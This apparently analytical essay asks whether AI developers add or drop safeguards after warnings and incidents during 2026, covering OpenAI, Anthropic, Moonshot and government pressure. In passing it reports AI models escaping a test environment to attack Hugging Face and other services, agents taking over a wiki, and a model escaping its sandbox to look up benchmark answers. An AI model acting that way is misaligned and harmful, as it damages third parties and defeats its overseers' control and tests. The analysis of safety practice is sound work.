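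There is little sign that warnings have driven many people away from AI. Kelley and colleagues cite Ipsos polls in which the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% in April 2026, despite growing hostility to AI in the press. In their own survey, people who used generative AI were about as likely as non-users to believe that it often makes mistakes, so evidently people can know about the mistakes and still use it. Among American children, FOSI found that AI use levelled off, at 74% in autumn 2025 and 72% the following spring. The lawsuit against OpenAI came shortly before that plateau, but so many children were already using AI that growth would probably have slowed anyway.

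Totals like these could hide many departures, because new users can outnumber those who leave. If careful users left, the share who check answers would fall, but the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests it could also rise. Their cards lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI. If those people are also the least likely to check answers and the first to leave, a warning would raise the share of users who check even if nobody started checking because of it.

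## Do AI developers add or drop safeguards after warnings and incidents?

A developer free-rides when it does less about safety because other developers' safeguards have lowered the risk. For instance, it might stop paying for research on monitoring AI agents because a rival's published methods have made a disaster less likely. Developers can also do less because their rivals do less, if they fear that bearing the cost alone would lose them customers or investors. After an incident, they may do more to avoid blame, lawsuits or new regulation.

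| Motive | After a rival strengthens its safeguards | After a rival weakens its safeguards | After a publicised incident at a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Does less | Does more | Does more, since the risk is higher than it seemed |
| Keeping up with competitors | Can afford to do more | Does less | Does less, if the incident reveals that rivals cut corners |
| Avoiding blame | Does more, so as not to stand out | Can do less without standing out | Does more |

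Even a free-rider would add safeguards after an incident at another company, so adding them then is weak evidence against free-riding. How a developer responds when a rival becomes safer is a better test, but there are fewer examples.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then isolated risky work more strictly, and it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned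 training run was still on hold in mid-August.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents since at least March (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*), but not every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever models above a certain level of ability use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't quickly rule out a serious breach. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

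OpenAI presented these steps as its own decision and took them after the attack, but the attack may not be the main cause. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It had also found signs that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the attack, might reach the cybersecurity level that its policy calls Critical. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any such model, so the company would have needed stronger protection for Astra even without the attack.

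The direct cost of the attack explains little of OpenAI's response. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for OpenAI. Holding back its largest training run probably cost far more.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow the release of its Astra model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risks. The delay was short. Astra had launched by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported heavy use of it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause in training a positive sign, but *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) also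 reports doubts about how well such efforts will hold up under market pressure.

There were also reports of cuts. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains. Several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, have also left. People leave companies for many reasons, and neither report suggests that OpenAI relaxed because its rivals had made AI safer. Companies announce the safeguards they add but seldom the ones they drop, so a list of announcements will exaggerate how much developers do after an incident.

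### When outsiders expose an incident

A developer usually learns of its own incidents before the public does, so publicity may play no part in its response. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that in July OpenAI noticed problems with an unreleased model and withdrew it from internal use for further testing. The company disclosed the problems itself, after withdrawing the model.

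Publicity has a clearer effect when outsiders reveal an incident that a company has kept quiet about. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts linked to OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, it published six incidents under that framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It published four more in October.

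The exposure very probably prompted the promise, since they were only a day apart. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was already working with dozens of regulatory agencies on the subject, so it may also have expected governments to demand such reports anyway.

A company that wants to avoid blame has reason to fix visible problems, but also to hide any that outsiders can't see. If disclosing an incident brings more bad press than silence would, publicity could reduce reporting, which is itself a safeguard because other developers can learn from the reports. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four October incidents as critical, yet neither discovered nor disclosed them until months after they happened. At least part of that delay was therefore a failure to notice, so OpenAI's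 disclosures are weak evidence either way.

### How rivals responded to each other

The Hugging Face attack also led to a change at Anthropic, whose models took no part in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to them. He argued that a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and that such a group might be able to do so within six to twelve months. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops, and to letting them publish what they found.

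By then OpenAI had announced new safeguards, which would have given a free-rider some reason to relax. Anthropic did more instead. But the attack may simply have persuaded Amodei that the danger was greater than OpenAI's safeguards could offset. He also gave a reason unrelated to the attack, that AI systems were doing a growing share of building their successors. Anthropic had also had similar, less severe incidents.

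OpenAI's reply is closer to a test of free-riding, because it shows how a developer responded when a close rival strengthened a safeguard. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Several things besides Anthropic's example could explain the promise. Altman said that slowing down had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and the day before his reply, Siddiqui had reported that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories. Former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, and some employees had resigned. OpenAI was also short of computing power, so it would give up less by slowing development. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*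 (2026), Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. That is a concern for reputation, which in the table leads a company to match its rivals.

Developers were also unlikely from the start to free-ride on each other's evaluators, because evaluators, like a developer's own pre-release tests, check only one company's models. A shared safeguard, such as a published method for detecting misbehaviour, would be a harder test of whether developers free-ride.

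Amodei calls this kind of matching the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can make safeguards strategic complements, because a company finds it harder to recruit without a practice that its rivals have adopted. However, the evidence is an executive's recollection of his own strategy, and a company may be interested in a practice but unwilling to pay for it. The mechanism also works only for safeguards that job candidates have heard of.

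Anthropic acted alone in admitting evaluators, but it made much of slowing down, the more burdensome safeguard, depend on what its rivals did. Amodei's plan left common limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies. Some of that coordination would need government support because competition law restricts what rivals may agree, so he asked Washington for a narrow waiver. By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and Amodei announced further voluntary steps towards rules he wants legislators to adopt.

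### Moonshot's training data

In late October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run once the company publishes the files. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth, and the new model was still much better at hacking than the old one.

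Moonshot said it made the removal voluntarily, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. The company had been under pressure for months. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) also places the decision amid wider fears about AI-assisted hacking. Moonshot would have made the same announcement whether it wanted to prevent misuse, reassure officials or look respectable to customers.

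In Moonshot's results, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a competing open model, solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Moonshot's model would have scored higher than that without the removal, but ended up slightly behind. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, but the removal has a limited effect, because somebody looking for a capable hacking tool can download DeepSeek's model instead. As with misuse filters, Moonshot had little protection from other developers' safeguards to free-ride on.

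### Policies that mention competitors

Some developers' safety policies take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version, says the company may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not increase, as The Decoder reported. A free-riding clause would instead let a company relax its safeguards once its rivals had good ones.

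The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminals want an AI model's help with an attack, and that 10 succeed in getting it when every capable model has safeguards. If one developer then releases a capable model without safeguards, nearly all 100 can use it, so a second developer that drops its safeguards adds almost nothing to the risk. Several companies with such clauses could then relax their safeguards one after another, each judging correctly that its own change made little difference.

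A report exposing a competitor's weak safeguards could trigger this by giving other developers a justification for lowering theirs, without any free-riding. So far, OpenAI's public record for 2026 mostly shows the opposite. It tightened its safeguards in August even though open models were already available and safety researchers had warned that protections on open models lag behind those on closed ones. This is weak evidence, because those models may not have been dangerous enough to meet the clause's terms. OpenAI has also said that it will revise the framework again.

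In February 2026, Anthropic voluntarily withdrew a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. This was about five months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack played no part. Anthropic attributed the change to competition. Ordinary commercial ambition would also explain it, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart, since a company that just wanted to go faster could give the same reason.

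OpenAI has since made a related argument for common rules. Under its proposal, developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their systems pass agreed levels of ability (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). One reason it gives is that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. On this view, as in the race models, a developer loses less by being cautious when its rivals are cautious too.

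### Pressure from governments

Safeguards that a government imposes are not evidence of voluntary uptake, but they are hard to separate from voluntary ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet Californian and European law. Its Preparedness Framework sets out practices that go beyond those laws. Some of what OpenAI did later that year may therefore have met a legal duty as well as a voluntary commitment.

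In the clearest case of compulsion that year, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal was not a voluntary safeguard, however cautious Anthropic was during those weeks.

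The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began in the summer of 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). This inquiry is harder to classify because a subpoena compels a company to hand over information without requiring it to change its safeguards, but a company that expects questions about its safety record has a reason to improve it first. Fear of regulators could partly explain why OpenAI expanded its monitoring that summer.

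Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call followed months of publicised incidents, but signing was also an easy way for companies to show goodwill to governments that might otherwise regulate them. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised access for outside evaluators two months earlier.

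A pledge of this kind could have the same effect as masks in the epidemic models if signing it relieved the pressure on companies to do something more expensive. Comparing what signers and non-signers do over the following year would be a first test of this, though the companies that signed may already have been more cautious.

### Do warnings advertise AI?

Critics often argue that leading AI developers' warnings are advertising, because a technology powerful enough to threaten the world must also be worth buying or investing in. If they are right, publicity could increase the danger by attracting money and rivals, even if every developer kept its safeguards. That would be a serious harm, but a separate one from free-riding.

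Much of the case depends on who issues the warnings and when. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was ahead of its competitors, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown would suit a company that is already ahead. Moonshot's announcement could also serve two purposes, since an 81% score on a hacking test is both a reason for concern and a measure of the product's capability.

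OpenAI spent August and early September telling the public that its Astra model had dangerous abilities. By 11 September, people were using it so much that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, Siddiqui reported. The warnings did not scare customers away. It is unclear whether they attracted any, because a much more capable model would have been popular without them.

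The main reply is that a company seeking only publicity could make the announcements without changing what it does. But OpenAI delayed research, paid for the extra computing that monitoring required and kept its largest training run on hold, and Anthropic let outsiders into its offices with the right to publish what they found. News that a company's agents have hacked other businesses is also an odd choice of publicity, especially when regulators are reading it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has kept warning of the risks even when this brought accusations of hype.

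That reply makes it unlikely that the warnings are only advertising. It does less to rule out that sincere warnings attract money, since investors can respond to a frightening account of a product's abilities whatever its author intended. A company about to sell shares might also think a reputation for safety is worth paying 20% more for part of its computing. Researchers could measure the effect on investment by comparing announcements of similar advances with and without a prominent warning, to see whether funding for the company and its rivals rose more after the announcements with warnings.

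### What data breaches could add

All these cases come from a handful of companies, during months when their models were also becoming much more capable. Data breaches are the nearest parallel that would allow a larger test, because they happen to many firms on known dates. Researchers could compare changes in security spending at companies whose competitor has just suffered a breach with changes at similar companies whose competitors have not.

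An increase in security spending after incidents at other firms would show that firms react to those incidents, but free-riders would react in the same way. A law that forced only some firms in an industry to improve their security would be a better test. If the improvements also made unregulated competitors safer, and those competitors then spent less on security, they would probably be free-riding. If thieves moved on to the competitors instead, as they can when a neighbour installs a burglar alarm, the competitors might spend more. That would not show that firms never free-ride, because these firms would have gained no protection from the improvements.

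Researchers could survey organisations that use AI directly about their safeguards. As in studies of users, they would have to follow the same organisations from before an incident until well after it, including any that stopped using AI. They would also have to record which safeguards a law, an insurer or a customer required, and what each organisation believed its competitors were doing. They would need to count cheap and expensive measures separately, because otherwise an organisation that wrote a new AI policy and then cut its testing budget could appear to have become more careful.
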